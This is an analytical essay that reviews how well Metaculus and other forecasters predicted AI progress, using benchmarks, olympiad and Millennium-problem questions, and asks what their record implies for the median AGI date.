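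By the second half of 2025, the median date Metaculus displayed for casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) had moved more than two decades earlier, to April 2044. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a solution before June 2030. If that chance was spread evenly over the intervening years, they gave about 7% to a solution by 20 November 2026 and about 93% to a later one or none. That puts the proof at about the 93rd outcome percentile, where a higher number means faster progress than forecast.

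The date displayed on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 by November. Many Metaculus users don't revise old forecasts, so active forecasters probably expected an earlier date by then, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He doubts, however, that anybody's real estimate was close to 2026.

Specialists did no better. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the Metaculus figure of 2035. Anthropic had earlier published some of Claude's work on a related problem and written that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof.

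Selection could exaggerate the surprise, since people tend to look up old forecasts for problems that have been solved. The question about the next Millennium problem avoids most of this bias because it covers all six that remained. Its forecasters gave a 25% chance to any solution before October 2028, or about 10% a year. If solutions were independent, that rate would imply about a 0.5% chance of two or more within a year. But the same advance in AI led to both, and a forecaster who had seriously considered such an advance would have given two solutions a much higher chance.

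Questions that mentioned AI directly had a mixed record. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) asked about a solution before July 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and no AI solved one by then. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) attracted more than 200 forecasters. Their median was 40% around December 2024 and 38% in November 2025, so it barely moved in a year that included the olympiad gold medals.

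A stricter question attracted far fewer forecasters. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerned a Millennium problem and also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Around January 2025, 14 people gave a 39% chance of this happening before 2030. Some months later, with 17 forecasters, Metaculus showed 26.5%, and the median date had moved from December 2033 to December 2035. Either a few people changed their minds or the three newcomers were more sceptical, but the difference matters little in such a small group.

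The forecast that came closest fits badly with the others. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people gave a median probability of 58%. Forecasting had closed by early 2025, well before the other site users gave less than 25% to nearly the same event. The earlier crowd may have had better judgement, or it may have shown the usual tendency to say "yes" too often, on a question where "yes" was correct.

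Even that question could resolve "no" if Metaculus follows the Clay Institute's prize decisions. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only once it has been published in a suitable outlet for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. In late November 2026 the institute still listed both problems as "active". It cannot award either prize before the autumn of 2028.

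Within about a week of the Riemann proof, real-money traders went from a 5% chance to over 50% that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

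## Whether forecasters systematically underestimated progress

The table below compares the main groups of questions. "Too slow" means forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and an asterisk marks forecasters outside Metaculus. The evidence ratings are rough judgements that take into account small crowds, overlapping questions and unclear outcomes.

| Questions | Outcomes from | Number | Time ahead | Forecasts were | Evidence |
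|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no AI questions | to mid-2021 | 41 | weeks to months | too fast | weak |
| AI date questions, including open ones | to mid-2021 | 41 | up to many years | slightly too fast | very weak |
| Tournament: benchmark scores | 2021–2023 | 32 | 4 to 22 months | too slow | weak to moderate |
| Tournament: papers, hardware, economy | 2021–2023 | 37 | 4 to 24 months | too fast | moderate for papers, weak for the rest |
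| GPT-4's compute, training cost, cluster size | 2023 | 3 | under a year | too slow | weak |
| MATH and MMLU, Hypermind* | 2022 | 2 | 9 to 11 months | much too slow | strong for that crowd |
| AI questions in the XPT* | 2024–2025 | 4 | 2 to 3 years | too slow | moderate |
| MATH and MMLU, after Minerva | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1 to 3 years | close at one year, too slow on MATH after that | weak |
| Olympiad gold medals | 2025–2026 | 2 | months to 5 years | far too slow in 2021, close by late 2024 | moderate |
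| FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2 | 9 to 13 months | too fast | weak |
| AI Digest survey, benchmarks* | 2025 | 5 | 1 year | mixed | moderate |
| Riemann hypothesis and next Millennium problem | 2026 | 3 | about 1 year | far too slow | moderate |

On Metaculus, the forecasts were too slow in four groups, too fast in four and mostly close in one. Outside Metaculus, two groups were clearly too slow and none was too fast overall. Much of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI therefore comes from forecasts made elsewhere.

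### A general tendency to underestimate AI

Forecasters don't appear to have consistently underestimated AI progress. Four Metaculus groups had forecasts that were too fast, and the tournament as a whole showed no detectable bias. If forecasters had consistently expected too little, most outcomes would have been above their medians, whatever the subject or year.

General pessimism about technology is even less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the XPT underestimated AI progress but were much too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about 30 times the actual amount.

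The size of the error on AI also depended on who was forecasting. On an XPT question about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, domain experts gave the actual result a 43.5% probability, while superforecasters gave it 20.1%.

AI researchers sometimes underestimated progress more than Metaculus users did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054. A year later, Metaculus users expected somebody, with or without AI, to solve the next Millennium problem by 2031. Both dates were far too late.

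### High test scores, low inputs and effects

Prieto suggested that AI might be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its resources and wider effects lagged behind expectations. This idea came from the tournament's results, so they can't confirm it, and the results of many later questions count against it.

The clearest counterexample is spending on training. Cotra and Piper report that both groups in the XPT expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Metaculus resolved its question about the most expensive run of 2023 at $178 million, near the top of that range seven years early. According to excerpts a reader posted below Cotra and Piper's essay, some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion.

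Forecasters also underestimated revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected about half of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning by the end of 2025. Todd reports that superforecasters on another panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Other effects fit Prieto's suggestion better. The AI Digest respondents expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. Todd says most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there wasn't one. Forecasts were too low for revenue, too high for public concern and about right for the economy, so "wider effects" is too broad a category.

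Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a related remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch's reviewer thought the survey largely supported him, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is important because customers' spending is one of the more direct signs that they find a product useful.

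Forecasters didn't consistently underestimate test scores either. The early forecasts for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were too high, and some scores in the tournament never rose.

An older survey suggests dividing the questions by ability instead. Cotra and Piper describe a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Progress in games and robotics was slower than the experts expected, while progress in language, including programming, was faster. They expected AI to write a simple sorting program in Python around 2026, and it did so in 2021. The stalled score on Montezuma's Revenge fits this pattern, but the image-recognition records that beat the tournament forecasts do not.

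### Too slow before 2023, then corrected

Forecasters may have underestimated progress until Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised them, and then raised their forecasts, sometimes too far. The MATH forecasts best support this explanation. Hypermind's users missed badly in 2022, and a year later Metaculus users, who had read about that miss, came within about four points of the result. The high early forecasts for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam could reflect overcorrection.

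The oldest evidence doesn't fit this pattern, though. In 2021 Dillon found that Metaculus forecasters had expected more AI developments than occurred. In Spiro's small sample of technology questions, forecasters even erred in the opposite order, expecting too much before ChatGPT and slightly too little afterwards.

The evidence from 2026 also suggests that forecasters hadn't fully corrected their error, since they were far out on the Millennium problems. Todd also reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, though part of that rise may come from the corrections Epoch made to the test in June. The rise makes the early Metaculus forecast look less wrong, because AI probably reached the predicted 65.7% less than nine months late. That is a small overshoot compared with the errors of several years or more on the olympiad and the Riemann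 hypothesis.

Forecasters probably learned something after 2022, since the one-year forecasts of 2023 and 2025 were much better than Hypermind's first attempt. But they learned about the kind of progress they had already seen, which helped them little in forecasting the next kind.

### Questions that people write, remember and resolve

The pattern could also come from the choice of questions. If so, the famous examples would show a large bias, and the bias would be smaller in any set of questions chosen in advance and counted in full. The bias in Dillon's date questions did shrink once he included those that had not yet resolved.

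The record can be lopsided because errors show up sooner when progress is faster than forecast than when it is slower. Metaculus' *When will AI pass Chollet's ARC* (2024) asked when an AI would score at least 85% on an older version of the ARC puzzles. The median forecast, from only four people, was 8 July 2026, and the question resolved more than 18 months earlier, on 20 December 2024. An equally large error in the other direction could not have come to light before 2028, and the question could have stayed open until the end of 2199.

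Metaculus gave the community a score of 0.4 on this question, almost the same as for a flat forecast, presumably because five months of forecasts have little effect on the score when the window is 175 years.

People also remember some results more than others. Steinhardt's 2021 contest had six questions, but Cotra and Piper reasonably discuss only MATH and MMLU, because the other four didn't concern the abilities of language models. This leaves out the image-recognition question on which forecasters had expected too much progress. Later accounts that mention only MATH and MMLU make the contest look more one-sided than it was.

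The choice of questions can skew the results in either direction. Question writers often ask about new tests on which AI does badly, and scores can jump as soon as somebody makes a serious attempt. They also often ask whether something dramatic will happen within months, and usually it doesn't. In 2023 Metaculus staff wrote that the best set of questions for judging a track record was "still an open question".

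Selection can't explain all of the underestimation, however. The tournament's organisers wrote its benchmark questions in advance, and Prieto counted every one that had resolved, including those where scores had stalled. The results were still above the forecasts on average. Hypermind's users also knew in 2021 which tests they were forecasting.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as an example chosen afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that critics could previously ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says the Riemann hypothesis was different because for three decades people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Still, people would have remembered the forecast much less if the problem had remained open, as P versus NP has.

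No single explanation fits every row of the table, but a combination fits reasonably well. Selection makes the underestimate look larger and more general than it was. The remaining underestimates mostly follow new methods: language models that could reason in 2022, reinforcement learning on hard problems in 2024 and 2025, and AI work on research mathematics in 2026. Between these advances, forecasters were often about right or expected slightly faster progress than occurred. However, this explanation was constructed after the results were known. It is also partly circular, because people tend to call an advance a breakthrough when it beats their forecasts.

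### How many independent tests there are

If a few advances caused most of the surprises, the questions provide much less evidence than their number suggests. For example, OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, could be counted as four surprises. According to Epoch AI, it sharply raised the best reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. It also caused the ARC question to resolve on the day of the announcement and the informatics olympiad question to resolve two months later.

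A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as a related set. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* independent outcomes would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

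For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30/9.7, or about 3.1. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as *n* grows. At this correlation, even a thousand questions are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the 30 questions would be equivalent to about 7.7.

The average percentile of the tournament's 32 benchmark outcomes was 13 points above 50, with a standard error of about 5 if the outcomes were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is again about 3.1 and the standard error is

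29 / √3.1 ≈ 16

A gap of 13 points or more, in either direction, would then arise by chance more than two times in five.

Nobody knows the true correlation, and 0.3 is only an illustration. It is difficult to estimate from one period, because an advance that raises every score by the same amount looks exactly like a shared mistake by the forecasters. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, their percentiles within a single tournament should have a standard deviation of about 24, compared with 29 if they were independent. In Prieto's data it was about 31, which suggests a correlation below 0.3. However, forecasts that are too narrow also spread the percentiles out, and many of these forecasts were too narrow.

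Epoch AI found that models' scores on the survey's five benchmarks were correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks all measure the same underlying capability. But the correlation varies from benchmark to benchmark. For example, o3 raised the RE-Bench record only from 0.60 to 0.61.

Separate crowds don't supply independent evidence if they have read the same news. Mühlbacher makes a similar point about combining forecasts. If several well-calibrated people say 70% for different reasons, the combined probability should be above 70%, but if they all rely on the same few sources, 70% may be right. Likewise, the failure of Metaculus, Hypermind and the XPT to foresee better reasoning by language models is closer to one mistake than three.

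Grouping the surprises by cause gives a similar result to the formula. The table has well over a hundred Metaculus questions, but perhaps four or five separate developments caused most of the clear misses. That is enough to make a bias plausible, though even unbiased forecasters would fairly often miss four or five developments in the same direction by chance.

### Whether the bias will last

In 2023 Mühlbacher asked whether the tournament's benchmark result was a statistical accident or a bias that would continue. Prieto was about 80% confident that the past bias was real, but thought forecasters had probably already become more bullish. A slowdown in AI progress could also remove the bias, but he said he wouldn't bet on one.

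Metaculus opened a question in response, which was a good test. Mühlbacher explained that an average outcome percentile above 50 on future benchmark questions would mean that forecasters had kept underestimating progress, and one below 50 could mean that they had overreacted to Prieto's analysis. No result appears to be public.

Cotra and Piper argued the opposite a month after Prieto. They expected many experts to be surprised again soon, mainly because experts were assuming far too little spending on training. Cotra thought the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025 and that the extra money would bring another jump in ability. More surprises did come, but both reinforcement learning and larger budgets contributed to them.

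Todd makes the broadest case for a lasting bias. He argues that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd says he underestimated it too. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early.

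His comparison has its own selection problem, because several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and he scored them in October. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, so an early count finds mostly underestimates and misses forecasts that are too high. Todd acknowledges one possible example, his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year. The 18 months he covers are also a single period of fast progress, so by the earlier reasoning they may amount to only one or two independent tests.

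Todd's explanation of his errors is more useful than the tally. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to the older trend, so he often forecast halfway between the two. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved, which sounds much like what Prieto expected.

A forecast from January 2026 shows the same compromise in numbers. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews her prediction of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR, where she works, would measure by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The forecast for December depended on which period she used to estimate how fast the horizon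 was doubling:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra forecast 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In March she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and that she should have relied on the latest year's data. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

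The disagreement about whether the bias will last is thus largely about whether growth will keep accelerating. Someone who extrapolates from an average of past growth will underestimate progress for as long as the acceleration continues. If growth settles at a steady rate, even a very fast one, the slow early years will drop out of the average and the error will fade without anyone becoming a better forecaster. Past forecasting errors can't show which will happen.

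Cotra's correction may also have gone too far. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but that figure is much closer to her January forecast than to her March one. She had also overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025, so her forecasts over two years don't consistently err in one direction.

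## What the record implies for the AGI dates

In mid-2026 the median Metaculus forecast put general AI in November 2030. If forecasters usually expect AI to advance more slowly than it does, the true date should be earlier. That argument needs four premises:

1. AI's abilities have grown faster than forecasters expected.
2. The errors came from a lasting habit, not from luck or one unusual period.
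3. The current AGI forecast still reflects that habit.
4. General AI depends on the kinds of ability that forecasters underestimated.

The record only partly supports the claim about past progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on the tournament's benchmarks and on famous mathematical problems, but their early forecasts for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam overestimated it.

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters' tendency to underestimate the pace of AI progress is real and lasting. He calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work well in other fields have underestimated its progress every year. AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions make the same error. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one in September.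 But Alexander also reports that some experts see no anomaly. "Every year" is also too strong, because some 2025 forecasts of benchmark scores were too low and others too high.

It is harder to tell whether the AGI forecast still reflects the habit of predicting milestones too late. The median date for general AI was 2047 in late 2021, and by mid-2026 forecasters had moved it about 17 years earlier. Some of them had presumably read that forecasts like theirs had this bias. A reader who moves the date earlier again for the same reason may be correcting for the same error twice.

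The remaining premise, that general AI will behave like the abilities forecasters underestimated, makes the most difference to the result.

### Moving the date by outcome percentile

Suppose general AI arrives at the same point in its forecast as the median benchmark result did in the tournament. That was the 74th outcome percentile, where a high number means fast progress, so 26% of the forecast's probability would lie before the arrival date. In the mid-2026 forecast on Metaculus, 25% lay before 26 March 2028 and 50% before 8 November 2030, which is 957 days later. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, general AI arrives on

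26 March 2028 + (26 − 25)/(50 − 25) × 957 days ≈ 3 May 2028

This is two and a half years before the median.

Now suppose it behaves like the tournament's questions about computing hardware and training compute, which had a median outcome percentile of 21. Then 79% of the probability lies before the arrival date, which puts it after October 2036, the forecast's 75th percentile. How long after depends on the shape of the curve. Measured from mid-2026, the three quartiles are about 1.7, 4.4 and 10.3 years away, so each is roughly 2.4 times as far off as the one before. If that pattern continues, the date is about 2038. (Correcting the spreadsheet mistake about January 2022 raises the compute percentile to 25 and brings the date back to October 2036.)

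Other groups of questions give other dates:

| If general AI behaves like | Outcome percentile | It arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| The next Millennium problem solved, as forecast in November 2025 | about 93 | early 2027 |
| Tournament benchmarks (median) | 74 | May 2028 |
| Tournament benchmarks, counting each measure once (average) | 62 | August 2029 |
| Open-source olympiad gold, as forecast in October 2024 | about 50 | November 2030 |
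| Tournament benchmarks forecast almost two years ahead (average) | 47 | mid-2031 |
| Tournament hardware and compute (median) | 21 | about 2038 |
| FrontierMath, as first forecast for 2025 | 11 | about 2047 |

These dates show how much the choice of comparison matters and are not forecasts. Every row starts from the same Metaculus distribution, yet the results differ by 20 years. Readers can therefore find a row to support their existing view, whether or not they expect AGI soon.

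A more cautious method gives the past errors only as much weight as their uncertainty allows. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that outcomes on AI questions average the 50th percentile, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Counting each measure once, the tournament's benchmarks averaged 62, with a standard error of about 8. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

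(50/10² + 62/8²) / (1/10² + 1/8²) ≈ 57

On the general AI forecast, the 57th outcome percentile falls in February 2030, nine months before the median. If the benchmark results were as closely related as in the earlier illustration, with a standard error of 16, the same calculation would move the date by less than five months. The starting uncertainty of 10 points is a guess, and a larger value would move the date further. But any reasonable value moves it much less than using the 74th percentile directly.

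### Forecasts made years ahead

The tournament's benchmark forecasts were made 4 to 22 months ahead, while the median date for general AI was more than four years away. Nobody knows whether errors in short-range forecasts resemble errors in longer-range ones.

Dillon's Rethink Priorities study of forecasting range found that the Metaculus community was only slightly less accurate at longer range. Its Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.151 for forecasts made less than a year before the answer and just under 0.17 for earlier ones. Most of the difference arose because forecasters gave less confident probabilities when the answer was further away. If those probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, the expected scores would have been 0.172 and about 0.193, so at both ranges the community did better than its stated uncertainty implied.

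Dillon found that forecasters said "yes" too often, and more so at longer range. That would be a reason to move the AGI dates later, but the questions Dillon studied covered all topics, and few had been open for more than two years.

Comparing different questions can also hide the effect of forecasting further ahead. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* found almost no correlation (0.02) between how far ahead a Metaculus forecast looked and its Brier score. Yet forecasts on the same question generally improved as its resolution approached. Both can be true if people ask easier questions about the distant future. For example, it is easier to predict whether a long-standing treaty will last another five years than who will win a close election next week.

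The date of general AI is presumably not one of the easy long-range questions, so good average scores at long range are little evidence that forecasts of it are accurate. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than chance. For Metaculus, the estimates ranged from less than a day to about 5 × 10²⁰ years, depending on the method, so we can't answer the question from this data.

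Historical records do not fill the gap. Old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, rarely came with probabilities and usually had no simple baseline for comparison, according to a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser that niplav quotes.

Forecasters also earn their reputations on near-term events. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at predicting these may not carry over to a radically new event many years away. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) likewise describes excellent forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

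The few long-range forecasts about AI itself give mixed evidence on whether forecasters underestimate progress. The tournament's forecasts tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but not when they were made almost two years ahead. However, the 2021 forecast for an olympiad gold medal was about 13 years too late, and Todd predicted in 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would reach 97% in 2030, when it was already 94% by September 2026.

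If forecasters consistently misjudged the speed of progress, their dates would be further off for more distant milestones. If AI advances 25% faster than they expect, a milestone they expect in one year arrives about two months early, and one they expect in 4.4 years arrives almost 11 months early. Over four years, however, a chip shortage, a new law or an unexpected method also has more time to change the speed.

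### Several tests and one system

A benchmark question resolves on one score, but the general AI question combines four tests: the Turing test, the model car, MMLU and the programming problems. Metaculus requires "a single unified software system", so a laboratory can't use a different program for each test.

The slowest part therefore decides the date. Suppose AI could pass the two written tests in 2026, the Turing test in 2028 and the car test in 2031. The date would be 2031, even if AI could pass the other tests two years sooner.

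That weakens the comparison with benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had scored above 90% on MMLU by 2025, so faster progress on MMLU can no longer bring the AGI date forward. The car test may take longest. It is a robotics task, and AI progressed more slowly in robotics than researchers had expected in the 2016 survey that Cotra and Piper describe.

The requirement also lowers the probability for any given year. If each of four tests had an independent 50% chance of being passed by some date, the chance of passing all four would be

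0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If the four tests were independent, each would need a probability of about 84% (0.5^(1/4)) for an even chance of passing them all. They are not independent, because a better model would probably help with several of them. If they were perfectly correlated, 50% on each would be enough, so the true requirement is between 50% and 84%. Forecasters who consider each test without combining the probabilities will expect AGI too soon.

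Many forecasters may not think about the tests and just enter a date for AGI as they understand the term. The definition makes a large difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that gave AGI forecasts in the spring of 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition required AGI to outperform an expert in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median was 2050, about 20 years later than on Metaculus, even though this definition did not require a robot.

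The panel was also made up of different people, so we can't be sure the definition explains the whole gap. But a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be too expensive or too narrow to meet the panel's definition, so an earlier Metaculus date would not imply an earlier date for AGI as the panel defines it.

### Somebody has to run the tests

Both AGI questions are about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system with the required abilities doesn't count until somebody recruits judges for the Turing test, gives the system a robot body for the car test, runs every test on that same system and publishes the results.

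AI companies have little commercial reason to run the tests that the AGI questions require. MMLU is an old test on which good AI models get similar scores, and assembling a model car has little commercial value. The Montezuma's Revenge record that the tournament tracked stopped improving after researchers lost interest in the game, and progress on parts of the AGI questions could stall for the same reason.

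Metaculus forecasters may already have predicted one AGI milestone too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* tracks the median date for weakly general AI as it moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026. The question was still open that summer, which would put the outcome percentile for that forecast below 50.

This is a single result, and it may reveal little about AI's abilities, because that question requires a system to learn Montezuma's Revenge. The forecast still counts as too early.

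Metaculus administrators could shorten the delay by accepting partial or indirect evidence, as they did when they resolved the informatics olympiad question from a paper about the previous year's problems. Or they could wait for the exact tests. For the general AI question, that choice could easily move the resolution date enough to cancel a nine-month adjustment.

### Whether the forecast drifts

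One check on a forecast doesn't require the question to resolve. If forecasters can already tell that they will probably raise a probability next month by more than they might lower it, they should raise it now. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, express this as

E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ

where pₜ is the probability at time *t* and E is the average over what might happen next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Well-calibrated probabilities must have it, so a predictable drift is a sign of error. If a platform's forecasts on many AI questions kept moving towards faster progress, its users were probably adjusting too slowly.

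The rule concerns the average change, not the most common one. A comment below *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero is 65% at the start. After a first roll without a zero, it falls to 61%, and it continues to fall on every day without one. The usual change is therefore a small drop. But one time in ten the probability jumps to 100%, and

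0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61% ≈ 65%

Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited slow, predictable changes in forecasts as a sign of poor reasoning. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) gives counterexamples, such as the die, in which a good forecaster's estimate usually moves in one direction and occasionally a long way in the other.

A median date is even less reliable for this purpose because it doesn't have to follow the rule. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median is then always 6.6 years away, so it moves one year later each year until AGI arrives, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. An average date should not drift this way, but nobody can calculate one here because, in February 2025, Metaculus users put 1.7% of their probability after 2199, with no upper limit.

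With those cautions, the general AI median has gone roughly as follows:

| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 |
| February 2025 | 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | 2030 |

Of the five changes to the median in the table, three were towards earlier dates and two towards later ones, a split that chance would often produce. The fall from 2047 to 2030 between 2021 and early 2025 looks as if forecasters were slow to accept how fast AI was moving, but the median had moved 15 years later before that, and it moved later again in 2025.

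Even a longer run of changes in one direction would be hard to interpret, because the rise of large language models could have justified several large ones. Around the time the median fell to 2036, the number of forecasters also rose from 284 to 354 in a month, so newcomers may have moved the median while existing users kept their old dates.

The probability of AGI by a fixed date is a better measure to follow, because it should be a martingale, with no predictable drift up or down. Interpolating between the published quartiles puts the chance of general AI before 8 November 2030 at about 52% in February 2025, 36% in the figures Metaculus displayed that autumn, and 50% in mid-2026.

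Denain and Steinhardt also give a limit on how much such a probability should move. On average, the squared changes over a question's whole life should add up to no more than p(1 − p), where *p* is the starting probability. Here the limit is about 0.25, and the squared changes between these snapshots add up to about 0.05, so the forecast has not swung implausibly, at least between the dates for which figures survive.

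A proper test for drift needs many questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that if a forecast rose one day, it usually fell slightly the next. Only forecasts on the most popular questions showed any sign of continuing in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. This is evidence against day-to-day sluggishness, but it can't rule out a bias that takes years to correct.

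### Why use the dates at all

These doubts matter less because there is no better forecast. In a 2023 analysis by Metaculus staff, the site's pooled forecasts at least beat simple baselines on every type of AI question. The main reservation is that they showed no such advantage in Grilo's small sample of forecasts made a year ahead.

Other forecasters have also made mistakes. The superforecasters in the XPT underestimated AI more than the domain experts did. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, looks back at the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and judges their forecasts for 32 milestones about right overall. But it also points out that respondents to a 2022 repeat of the survey often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached.

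AI company leaders have done better recently. Todd estimates that the things they promised within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. He also ranks *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its speed. At that pace, a development placed two years into the scenario takes 2.2 to 2.9 years. The scenario described its writers' most likely path, which was faster than their median, so even they thought slower progress more likely than not.

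Replacing Metaculus with whoever did best over those 18 months would be risky, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will come out near the top in a period of fast progress. Company leaders also tend to leave AGI undefined, which 80,000 Hours lists as a weakness of their forecasts. In January 2025, those forecasts implied about a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 doesn't define AGI either, as Lee observes, so there will be no clear way to score its prediction of "AGI 2027". By the report's own count, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

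The Metaculus questions have written criteria, thousands of forecasts and a public history. Those are good reasons to start from their dates, provided readers don't treat the median as precise.

The record justifies moving the general AI median earlier by several months at most, and the need to run several tests on one system could offset that shift. It is therefore reasonable to leave the median at about 2030. An adjustment of a few months would also be small compared with how much the median has moved.

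The range deserves more attention than the median. In a recount of Prieto's spreadsheet for Open Philanthropy, 31 of the tournament's 69 outcomes fell inside the interquartile range, close to the expected half, but only 10 of the 32 benchmark outcomes did. In Dillon's older sample, 2 of 16 outcomes did. The tournament and Dillon's sample together give 33 of 85, or 39%.

A reader might therefore give about a 40% chance, instead of 50%, to general AI arriving between March 2028 and October 2036. For the official resolution, most of the other 10 percentage points belong after 2036, because someone has to run all the tests first. A reader who cares about what AI can do, tested or not, has reason to put more of those points before March 2028.
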